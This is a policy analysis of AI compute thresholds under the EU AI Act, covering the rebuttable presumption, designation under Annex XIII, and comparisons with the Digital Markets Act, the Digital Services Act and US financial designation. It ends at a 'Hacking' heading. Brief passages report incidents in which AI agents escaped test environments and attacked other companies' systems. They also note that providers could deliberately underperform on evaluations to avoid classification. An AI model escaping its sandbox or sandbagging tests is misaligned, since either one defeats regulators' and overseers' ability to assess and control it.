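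A regulator with a growing list of models needs more staff or fewer duties to enforce. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. If the Commission hired nobody else and every model in the forecast reached the European market, there would be about two models per person at the end of 2026 and between four and five at the end of 2028.

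### The same ability from less compute

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of r each year. A level that takes C FLOP today will take C ÷ rᵗ FLOP after t years. If r is 3, a level that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. If r is 6, it will take about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

Nobody knows r with much confidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the estimates. A 2024 study put r at 3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) got 6 with its main method, and between 2 and 50 for different families of models. The Epoch post's author personally guesses 10, and puts an 80 percent chance on r being between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives a higher estimate in *Catch-Up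 Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It follows only the cheapest model to reach each level of ability, which is arguably what a regulator worried about small developers should watch.

| Fall in compute needed per year | What took 10²⁵ FLOP, two years later | Time for the compute needed to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 40 months |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
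| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²³ | 12 months |
| 50 times | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 7 months |

The last column also shows how long it would take before a developer could match a model just above the American threshold using only as much compute as the European threshold. The author's best guess is a year.

The estimates vary so much partly because researchers have so few models to compare. A common method is to pick a level of ability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls as new models come out. But OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that means the compute needed falls about 244 million-fold a year. Fourteen months after GPT-4, DeepSeek-V2 matched it with about a twentieth of the compute, a less extreme rate of about 14-fold a year, but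 a single pair of models is weak evidence.

The rate may also depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that better methods help large training runs much more than small ones. At about 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, a decade of improvements might cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20, whereas an earlier estimate for the whole field was 22,000. If so, a yearly rate measured on the largest models will overstate how quickly small ones catch up. However, the experiments used runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the results to models near the legal thresholds requires a lot of extrapolation.

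### Raising or lowering the number

The right correction depends on what the threshold is for. Transformer's defence of compute thresholds favours raising the number gradually. Regulators would test each new generation of models and, if they found nothing dangerous, move the threshold up to just below the next generation. Only a handful of the largest companies would ever have to comply. The article leaves open whether the number should eventually fall as dangerous abilities reach smaller models.

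Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest run at the time. Suppose also that each year the largest run grows fivefold and the compute needed for the ability falls sixfold. After one year, the ability takes about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run has risen to 5 × 10²⁶, so new models with the ability can already fall below it. They can fall below a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ in the second year, and one of 10²⁵ in the third.

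A regulator could keep covering the ability by lowering the threshold. To keep pace with a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to drop to about 4.6 × 10²² within three years. Epoch counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ in May 2025, so a threshold that low would cover hundreds of models, most of them harmless. Compute thresholds are therefore much better at finding new abilities when they first appear than at following them as they spread. A threshold meant to find new abilities should rise over time, and lawmakers need some other means of dealing with models that take little compute to train but have old, dangerous abilities.

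### Who can change the number

No legislature or regulator appears to have changed a compute threshold already in force, although several have the power to do so.

In the EU, the Commission can update the thresholds without a new law. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires it to amend them when necessary so that they "reflect the state of the art". It does this by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The Commission consults national experts, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the act within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time, so developers would know about a change months ahead. Its direction would be harder to predict, because the article mentions both better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the number, and more efficient hardware, which makes large runs cheaper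 and is a reason to raise it.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The EU amended other parts of the Act that summer, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text as of 27 July 2026.

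California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them. Only the legislature can change the definitions, so a new number requires a bill and the governor's signature. This process gives companies plenty of warning, but it could easily take a year or more, and legislators may ignore the department's advice.

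American federal agencies usually change numbers by rulemaking, in which they publish a proposal, take public comments and issue a final rule that companies can challenge in court. Executive Order 14110 let the Commerce Department revise its reporting threshold this way. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 that kept the figure of 10²⁶, but hadn't finished it when President Trump revoked the order four months later. Kumar and Manning note that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security could also adjust the 10²⁶ threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules from January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. The change of president affected both thresholds more than any technical review did.

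Lawmakers can also give a number an expiry date. The final version of SB 1047 would have used 10²⁶ until January 2027, when a state agency was to set a new figure. If the agency didn't act, the old figure would stay in force. This default prevents a gap in the law, but it also lets the agency do nothing. Without a default, somebody has to act, but developers planning a long training run would not know what number will replace the old one. Replacing a number sooner also leaves less time to benefit from the work of setting it.

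A legislature could instead write a schedule into the law that changes the number by a known amount each year, so companies could plan years ahead. But a schedule for lowering the number would need an estimate of r, and the range of 2 to 50 implies a reduction of anywhere from fourfold to 2,500-fold over two years. A schedule for raising it is more realistic because the growth of the largest runs is easier to estimate. Even this trend can break, though, as shown by the fact that no known run is larger than Grok 4.

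### Thresholds that follow the leaders

Relative thresholds need no further decisions once a formula is in place. Some researchers already define frontier models this way. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses the term for models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses performance instead and includes general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

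Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could look up the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model that took at least a tenth as much compute. Their forecast of about 15 new models a year makes this attractive to an office with few staff. Developers would find it much less predictable than a fixed number, because they would need to know how much compute their leading rival had used, which companies mostly keep secret. One very large run could also change which new models were covered.

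The threshold could change abruptly, as it would have in early 2025. At the start of January, the largest model in Kumar and Manning's data was Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold would have been a tenth of that, 5 × 10²⁴. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February at about 3.4 × 10²⁵, would have been well above it. Grok 3 came out the same month at 4.6 × 10²⁶, so the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10²⁵ in April. If Anthropic had waited until then to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have been exempt, even though it was about as capable as Grok 3.

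The definition used by Brundage and colleagues would still have covered it, and would also cover a cheap model that matched last year's best. But applying the definition requires measuring performance, which can't be done until the model exists. Models with a dangerous ability would also fall outside the definition after about a year, just as more people became able to build them.

A regulator could remove most of the uncertainty in a relative compute threshold by publishing a number once a year and applying it only to training runs that start afterwards. Developers could report their compute to the regulator confidentially, so companies wouldn't have to guess what their rivals had used, and the regulator could round the published figure to avoid revealing exactly how much the leading developer had used. A company would then know before it started training whether the law covered its model,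 and the number would never be more than a year or so behind.

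## How does the EU's rebuttable presumption work?

The EU can make an exception for a single model without changing its compute threshold, because crossing 10²⁵ FLOP creates only a rebuttable presumption. A rebuttable presumption is a legal conclusion that follows from one fact unless the affected party disproves the conclusion. For example, many legal systems presume that someone who has been missing for seven years is dead, unless that person comes home. Under the AI Act, the fact is the amount of compute, and the conclusion is that the model has "high impact capabilities". The provider, the Act's word for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, has to prove otherwise.

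### A relative test and an absolute number

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the legal test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard rises as the most advanced models improve. The Act presumes that a model meets it if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that stays fixed until the Commission amends it.

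The numeric threshold and the judgment-based standard fitted together well at first, when the threshold was roughly the compute used to train the leading models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies had models with systemic risk. But training Grok 4 later took about 50 times as much compute as the threshold. A total of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the same as GPT-4's, is therefore poor evidence of leading ability now, though it was good evidence in 2023.

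The Act's drafters partly expected this. Recital 111, one of the Act's explanatory notes, states that compute was "one of the relevant approximations" for capability when the Act took effect. It adds that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk (quoted from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51 Classification of General-Purpose AI Models*).

It is also unclear how many models count as "the most advanced", which could mean the best three or the best thirty. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines say the required level will change over time, but they give no score and no number of models. Article 51 calls for assessors to use benchmarks, but the text in force in July 2026 named none.

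The presumption works in only one direction. A model below 10²⁵ FLOP can still have high-impact capabilities, and its provider then has the extra duties. But the guidelines require a provider to notify the Commission only if the model passes the compute threshold or is a large enough modification of a model that already has systemic risk. A company whose small model matched the most advanced models would have the extra duties but, on the Commission's reading, would not have to report the model. Article 52 seems broader, because its wording requires notification of any model that meets the capability test. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold itself if it learns of the model's capabilities.

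### Two weeks to notify

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose language model using 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold. It wants a cheap, reliable product and expects the model's test results to be similar to those of Llama 3.1-405B, far below those of the leading models.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will. Under the guidelines, a provider should estimate its compute before the large pretraining run starts, since it has to reserve the chips by then anyway. If the estimate meets the threshold, the two weeks therefore begin before training does. If the estimate had been 9 × 10²⁴, the company would have had to keep checking its total during training and after release, and to notify the Commission if later work brought the total up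 to the threshold.

The notification can be short. The company reports its compute to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate. If the company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the company.

Article 52(2) lets a provider present its arguments against the classification "with its notification", so the company may have to make its case before it has a model to test. The guidelines therefore accept forecasts. The company could train several much smaller versions, plot their scores against compute and extend the curve to 2 × 10²⁵. This works better for overall scores than for abilities that appear abruptly, as arithmetic did in GPT-3. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines provide for a second filing once real results exist, though the company could presumably submit them while the Commission is still deciding.

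### What the company has to prove

The company must show that its model, because of its specific characteristics, "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks. Under the guidelines, the company can show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which is enough because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities. Alternatively, it can accept that the model is as capable as the most advanced models and argue that it still presents no systemic risk.

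The second argument looks almost impossible to win, because the Commission will not exclude a model on the strength of its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and it is hard to think of a leading general-purpose model that would be harmless without them. In the Commission's view, the risk is still there and the provider still has to manage it, so safeguards count only towards the duty to reduce risk.

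The company will therefore argue about its model's capability. The guidelines ask for benchmark results or forecasts, and strongly advise providers to add other facts that affect capability, such as the model's design, its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the amount and preparation of its training data, the training techniques, and the tools it is likely to use. These details help officials judge whether the scores are believable. For example, a model that can run code or search the web may be able to do more than its scores on written questions suggest.

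The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. This helps the company, because its training run used only twice the threshold amount of compute and one twenty-fifth as much as Grok 4's.

The standard of proof is high. Under the guidelines, the provider must produce the evidence, and the test is whether its arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Uncertainty in the provider's forecast counts against it. Suppose the best models score 150 and the provider forecasts a score of 128, give or take 8. Even the top of that range, 136, is well short of the leaders, so the provider has a strong case. If the forecast were 128 give or take 25, the range would reach 153 and the Commission could reasonably reject the argument.

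Under the Act's definition, the company with the narrower forecast should win, since its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. But many other companies could make the same argument. Kumar and Manning forecast that only about half of the new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 will use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. If a tenth is a rough guide to which models are near the frontier, the companies behind the other half would have a fair claim to exceptions. The Commission would have to grant exceptions routinely or read "most advanced" very broadly, and its guidelines allow either.

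### Acceptance, rejection and review

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. The Commission must give reasons whichever way it decides. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the extra duties continue to apply in the meantime.

| What happens | When the extra duties apply | How the result can change later |
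|---|---|---|
| The provider doesn't contest the presumption | From the moment the model meets the condition | Article 52 gives no right to reassessment |
| The Commission rejects the arguments | From the moment the model meets the condition | Article 52 gives no right to reassessment |
| The Commission accepts the arguments | Until it informs the provider | The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially; the Commission can reverse its decision or designate the model |
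| The Commission designates a model on its own judgment | From the moment it informs the provider | The provider can request reassessment after six months, with new reasons |

Article 52(5) gives the right to reassessment after six months only to providers whose models the Commission has designated individually. It doesn't mention providers whose arguments the Commission rejected. If the Commission turned down the company in the example, its case would get stronger every month as the leading models moved further ahead, but under the guidelines the Commission compares a model with the state of the art at the time of notification. The company might persuade officials to look again or challenge the decision in the EU courts, but it couldn't insist on a review as a designated provider can.

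A classification based on a numeric threshold has no regular route to review, while a decision based on officials' judgment of a model does. This seems the wrong way round, because the threshold is more likely to go out of date. Extending Article 52(5) to rejected arguments against classification would fix this.

If the company rebuts the presumption, it must still meet the ordinary duties for general-purpose models. It must also notify the Commission again if, for example, new post-training greatly improves the model's scores.

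### Who bears the doubt

Without a presumption, the Commission would have to examine each model and show that it was a leading one. Suppose 30 new models cross the threshold in a year, of which ten are clearly leading models, ten clearly aren't and ten are doubtful. The Commission would have to study all 30 and would probably lose the doubtful cases. With the presumption, it studies only the models whose providers object, perhaps 20, and the doubtful ones stay covered. Keeping doubtful models covered is sensible under the filter argument. The smaller workload also suits the Commission's AI Office, which has a small staff to enforce these rules.

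The presumption avoids most of the inquiries that a fixed threshold would avoid, because regulators need one only when a company objects. It also does less harm than a fixed threshold when a harmless model is above the line.

A company has more reason to contest the presumption if it expects a quick decision. Suppose the extra duties would cost €8 million over the model's life, including €5 million before release, and preparing the arguments costs €500,000. If the Commission decides before the company has spent anything on the duties, winning saves €8 million, so filing is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least one in sixteen. If the decision comes only at release, the €5 million has already been spent and winning saves €3 million, so the chance must be at least one in six. Slow decisions would therefore discourage some good objections, though fast ones would attract weak objections.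 The duties still apply while the Commission considers the arguments, so a company can't delay them by filing.

Shifting the burden also affects what the Commission learns. A provider that accepts the classification initially reports little more than one number and a method, while one that objects sends scores, design details and data practices. The Commission would therefore receive its most detailed early files about the models that probably matter least, and it has to learn about the leading models through their providers' later duties. An objecting provider also wants its scores to be low. It can choose tests that its model does badly on, or make little effort to get good answers, and the results may still be accurate for the tests it ran. Officials can compare the file with the provider's advertising, where it has the opposite incentive, and can withdraw their acceptance of an objection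 if it rested on misleading information.

The number itself is harder to check. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society and other groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' compute and evaluation results. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts helps the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but the panel can only assess the data it gets.

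### The record up to December 2026

No rebuttal, accepted or rejected, appears to be public. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but it does not appear to have published one. A list would let outsiders notice that a model well above the threshold was missing and ask why, so until it is published, a company could win an exemption and its rivals might never hear of it.

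Providers may have raised few objections. They have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, and many of the weaker models on Epoch's list qualify. A large developer that already runs a safety programme for its best model also gains little by getting another one exempted. And a startup may not want to tell a regulator in writing that its new model is far behind the competition.

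The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models, order a provider to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the AI Office still prefers technical talks with providers and may use these powers when talks are not enough.

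The first formal requests for information went out in August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. A legal briefing on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, gives 24 August, which fits Borak's report better. The Mondaq briefing describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had published no summary of their training data, and asked them to provide one and explain their copyright practices. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. The AI Office must therefore have some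 working list of such providers, even if it hasn't published one.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents, but officials lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said investigations were possible. The questions concern how providers manage risk, and none is known to involve a dispute over whether a model belongs in the category.

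The incidents have raised another question about timing, because some of the models were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying the rules won't be applied during testing unless a model gets out and affects the EU market. The guidelines, however, start a model's life at its pretraining run and call for risk assessment throughout. If the official's view prevails, the company in the example would have to report its model before training it, but the Commission would normally enforce the safety duties only after release.

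## How can a regulator designate a model that no number catches?

The EU's presumption applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission needs another way to cover a model like o4-mini, which Epoch AI estimates is below that threshold although it scored close to the best models of its time. Article 52(4) of the AI Act lets the Commission designate such models. Designation is a regulator's decision that a particular model or company falls in a regulated category. Financial and platform regulators already have similar powers, and companies have challenged some of their decisions in court.

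### Seven criteria without weights

To designate a model, the Commission must find that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models (Article 51, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). The Commission must take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists in full.

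The table applies them to two hypothetical models, both below the compute threshold. One is a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one that solves hard problems nearly as well as the leading models. The other is a moderately capable chatbot model that thousands of European firms use for customer service.

| Annex XIII criterion | Small, strong model | Popular, mediocre model |
|---|---|---|
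| (a) Number of parameters | Small: counts against designation | Medium: counts against |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Small but very good: counts for | Large but ordinary: neutral |
| (c) Training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP: counts against | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP: counts against |
| (d) Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | Text and code: neutral | Text and images: neutral |
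| (e) Benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and tools | Near the leaders, works unaided for hours: counts strongly for | Far behind: counts against |
| (f) Reach in the EU market | 400 business users: counts against | 25,000 business users: counts for |
| (g) Registered end users | 50,000: counts against | 12 million: counts for |

Each model has two criteria in its favour, so the result depends on how the criteria are weighted, which the Annex doesn't specify. The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which suggests that it could designate the small model mostly on criterion (e).

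The popular model is harder to designate because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which this model lacks. But Article 51 also covers models with an equivalent "impact", and recital 111 treats wide reach as a separate reason for concern. The Commission would rely on Article 51 and the recital, while the provider would rely on the definition. No court appears to have settled the question.

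Criterion (f) has its own numeric threshold. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market if the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Reaching that number settles one of the seven criteria, but it creates no presumption that the model belongs in the systemic-risk category, and the overall judgment remains open.

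The threshold of 10,000 registered business users is low, since the EU has more than 30 million businesses and about one in 3,000 would be enough to meet it. It is also hard to apply. A registered user may have stopped using the model a year ago. Nobody has to register to run a model whose weights are free to download, so an open model could be widely used in European industry without having any registered users. And if a software firm builds a model into a product with 50,000 business customers, the Annex doesn't specify whether the model has one business user or 50,000.

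The Commission's research centre has published outside studies that could make the criteria more precise. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the AI Office would add up figures that most companies already track. Providers with a few thousand users wouldn't have to report, while models reaching millions of people could face more oversight. Another study in the series, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes condensing the results of many benchmarks into a simple measure of capability.

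Neither study binds the Commission, but Article 52(4) allows it to specify and update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act, the same procedure it would use to change the compute threshold. Writing a user count or a benchmark score into the Annex would turn part of the standard into a rule, much as happened with heating in Korobkin's example of habitable apartments.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

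The Commission can start a designation on its own initiative, but it first has to notice the model, and providers below the compute threshold usually don't have to report theirs. The Act therefore lets the scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The panel must name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and give its reasons.

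Oddly, Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, not alerts that a model meets the conditions for the category. This probably matters little, because the Commission can open a case itself in response to either kind of alert.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) governs how the panel works. Members may prepare an alert at any time, but a majority of the whole panel, currently 31 of 60 members, must vote to send it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or take other measures. If it decides to do nothing, it closes the alert. The regulation requires the office to give reasons for refusing the panel's requests for company data, but not for closing an alert.

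Getting company data is also laborious. At least a third of the panel's members must support a request, the AI Office must find it necessary and proportionate, and only the few members working on the task may see the data. The panel can assess an open model without company data, because its members can download and test the model themselves. It would struggle more with a closed model that its provider sells to a few business customers.

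The pay rules may weaken the panel further. The regulation provides for paying members for tasks the AI Office requests, so members who investigate a model on their own initiative would apparently be unpaid. Most members have university jobs. This seems a poor arrangement, because the EU relies on the panel to find models its threshold misses.

The panel is still new. The European Commission appointed it in June 2026 and called a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of models, according to the Commission's page on the panel. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. They first met in person on 23 November and discussed the scope of their early work on model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds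 second regular meeting*.

The Commission has announced no qualified alert and no designation under Article 52(4). Some websites claim that it has already designated models, but they cite no decision. The lack of designations isn't surprising, since the companies at the centre of the autumn's incidents train models above the compute threshold.

### Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

The best evidence on how designation might work comes from the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms, called gatekeepers, treat the businesses and consumers that depend on them. It combines three tools that the AI Act later used: a presumption based on numeric thresholds, a chance to rebut it, and a power to designate companies that fall below the thresholds.

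To be presumed a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, a company needs a yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. It must also run an important service, such as an app store or a search engine, with at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Unlike Annex XIII, the Digital Markets Act counts active users and explains how to count them.

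| Service | Did it meet the numbers? | What the Commission decided |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Yes | Rejected ByteDance's arguments and designated it in September 2023 |
| Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser | Yes | Accepted the companies' arguments in September 2023 |
| Apple's iMessage; Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service | Yes | Accepted the companies' arguments in February 2024, after an investigation |
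| Apple's iPadOS | No, it had slightly too few end users | Designated it in April 2024, after an investigation |
| Facebook Marketplace | Yes at first, but later it had too few business users | Designated it in September 2023 and removed it in April 2025 |

In its first round, the Commission designated 22 services that met the numeric thresholds and eventually exempted seven others that also met them. About a quarter of the qualifying services were therefore exempted, although the law, like the AI Act, describes such exemptions as exceptional. The companies had argued that these services were not important gateways between businesses and customers. The rebuttal process evidently works when a service is large but has little power over the businesses that use it.

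ByteDance, which owns TikTok, contested its designation in the EU's General Court. It argued that its market value came mostly from its business in China and that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Google, not an entrenched platform. The court dismissed the case in July 2024. It found that TikTok had grown quickly even after its rivals launched similar video services and that ByteDance hadn't done enough to cast doubt on the presumption. The court had earlier refused to suspend the designation, so ByteDance had to comply during the case.

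The judgment matters for AI because the Commission's guidelines for AI models use almost the same test for rebuttals. A provider that objects to the 10²⁵ threshold can expect the Commission to cite ByteDance's defeat. But the judgment helps less with a model below the threshold, where no presumption applies and the Commission has to prove its case itself.

The iPadOS decision is closer to what Article 52(4) requires. Apple's tablet operating system had 11 times the required number of business users but fell just short of the end-user threshold. After investigating for about eight months, the Commission concluded that consumers were locked in to the system and that businesses depended on it to reach them. It also expected the number of end users to keep rising.

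This was a fairly easy case because Apple was already a gatekeeper for other services, the law listed the factors to consider, and the system nearly met the numeric thresholds. An AI model that performed as well as the leading models but used a twentieth of the threshold compute would fall much further short of its threshold, so the Commission would have to base its decision almost entirely on evidence of what the model can do.

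### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act, a companion law on illegal content and other online harms, leaves officials less discretion. The Commission designates any online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It can't designate a service below that number, and a company can't avoid designation by showing that its service is harmless.

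Regulators still need judgment to decide what counts as a search engine. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as one, making it the first AI assistant with that status. Mondaq reports that OpenAI had declared about 159 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search function, three and a half times the threshold. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service", a generative AI system that works as a search engine because it can search the web in response to a user's question. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include assessing systemic risks, hiring independent auditors and giving researchers access to data.

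The Commission designated ChatGPT some ten months after OpenAI reported about 120 million users for the search function in October 2025, a figure well above the threshold. Deciding on the category seems to have taken longer than checking the number. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated the same day as a very large platform, had only about 46.6 million users, less than 4 percent above the threshold, but its category was easier to settle.

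Even a user count can require judgment. The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers, and the Digital Services Act covers only the outside sellers' part of the site. Zalando argued that about 30 million people had used that part, while the Commission counted all 83 million visitors. In September 2025 the General Court sided with the Commission because Zalando couldn't show which visitors had seen the outside sellers' products. AI providers could face the same dispute over criteria (f) and (g) in Annex XIII, especially if they sell one model through several products. The AI Act classifies models, while the Digital Services Act classifies services, so OpenAI's 159 million search users don't automatically count as users of any particular model.

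### MetLife and the US stability council

The United States has tried a form of designation that relies much less on numbers. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior financial regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. The council can place a company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's financial distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The law lists factors to consider, and at least two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, must agree.

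In 2012 the council published guidance on how it would use this power, with numbers used only to screen companies. The council would review any company that had at least $50 billion in assets and crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt, and would then decide case by case.

The council designated four companies, including the insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge in Washington, Rosemary Collyer, struck down its designation. She found that the council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it. The guidance had indicated that the council would consider a company's vulnerability to financial distress, but for MetLife it assumed the distress and considered only the consequences. It also assumed that MetLife's trading partners would suffer serious losses without properly estimating them. The council refused to consider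 what designation would cost the company, which the judge thought a reasonable regulator had to do. She did not hold that the council lacked the power to designate MetLife or that the company was too small to be dangerous.

The government appealed, but the case ended in early 2018 after the Trump administration stopped defending the designation. The council had already released General Electric's finance arm in June 2016, after the company sold much of the business that had worried regulators. The system worked as intended in that case, since the company reduced its risk to escape the extra supervision. The council released the insurer AIG in 2017 and Prudential, the last of the four, in October 2018.

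The Commission would have an easier task than the council in one respect, because it can compare a small model's abilities with those of the leading models today, while the council has to forecast whether a rare event, an insurer's collapse, would endanger the economy. But if the Commission designated a model for its "impact", its task would be more like the council's, especially if it assumed that wide use causes harm without estimating how much.

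EU judges also tend to leave complex technical assessments to the Commission and mainly check whether it got the facts right, gave adequate reasons and followed the proper procedure. They are therefore less likely to overturn a designation on the science. They could still overturn one if the Commission repeated the mistake that lost the council its case, which was to publish one method and then use another without explaining why.

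### Deadlines and later review

All four regimes publish criteria and let companies challenge a designation in court. They differ more in how quickly officials must decide and in how a designation ends.

| Regime | Time allowed for a decision | How a designation ends |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | 45 working days if the company meets the numbers; a target of 12 months if it doesn't | The Commission reviews it at least every three years, or earlier if the facts change |
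| Digital Services Act | None set | The service stays below 45 million users for a full year |
| US stability council | 60 days after a hearing, but no limit on the earlier inquiry | The council reviews it every year |
| AI Act, Article 52(4) | None set | The provider may ask for reassessment after six months, with new reasons |

Delay in designation matters more for AI than for platforms or insurers. The council took about 17 months to designate MetLife after telling it that it was under close review. Insurers change slowly, so the evidence was still relevant when the council decided. But open-weight AI models match the best closed ones in cyber ability within months. If the Commission spent eight months on a newly released open model, as it did on iPadOS, people would have downloaded many copies before the provider's extra duties began, and other developers would probably have released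 something better.

A designation under the AI Act covers a single model, whereas the iPadOS designation under the Digital Markets Act covers each new version of the system. A new pretraining run usually produces a new model, so the Commission might have to start again every year with a company that repeatedly built strong models below the threshold.

A deadline of perhaps three months would help, though it would also lead to thinner reasoning, which is easier to overturn. The Commission could save time without weakening its reasoning by publishing in advance the benchmarks it will use, a score that normally indicates equivalent capability, and a method for counting users. It could then check individual models against them. Developers could aim just below the published score, but the Commission could still designate their models under the other Annex XIII criteria if it explained why the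 score was misleading in that case.

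## Can tests of capability replace the number?

If the European Commission published a benchmark score for designating small models, lawmakers might reasonably ask why they also need a compute threshold. A law could instead cover every model that can do something dangerous, however much compute its developer used. It would then include a strong small model like o4-mini and leave out a large weak one like Llama 3.1-405B. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a threshold that matches the lawmakers' aim, so a law meant to stop people misusing particular abilities would classify models by tests of those abilities. An outsider with access to a model can also repeat such a test, whereas checking a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's machines.

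A law based on capability tests requires someone to choose a harm to prevent, choose tests that show whether a model could contribute to it, get the model's best performance on those tests, set a threshold score and decide whether the result reaches it. All of these steps take judgment, though much less for hacking than for biology.

### Hacking

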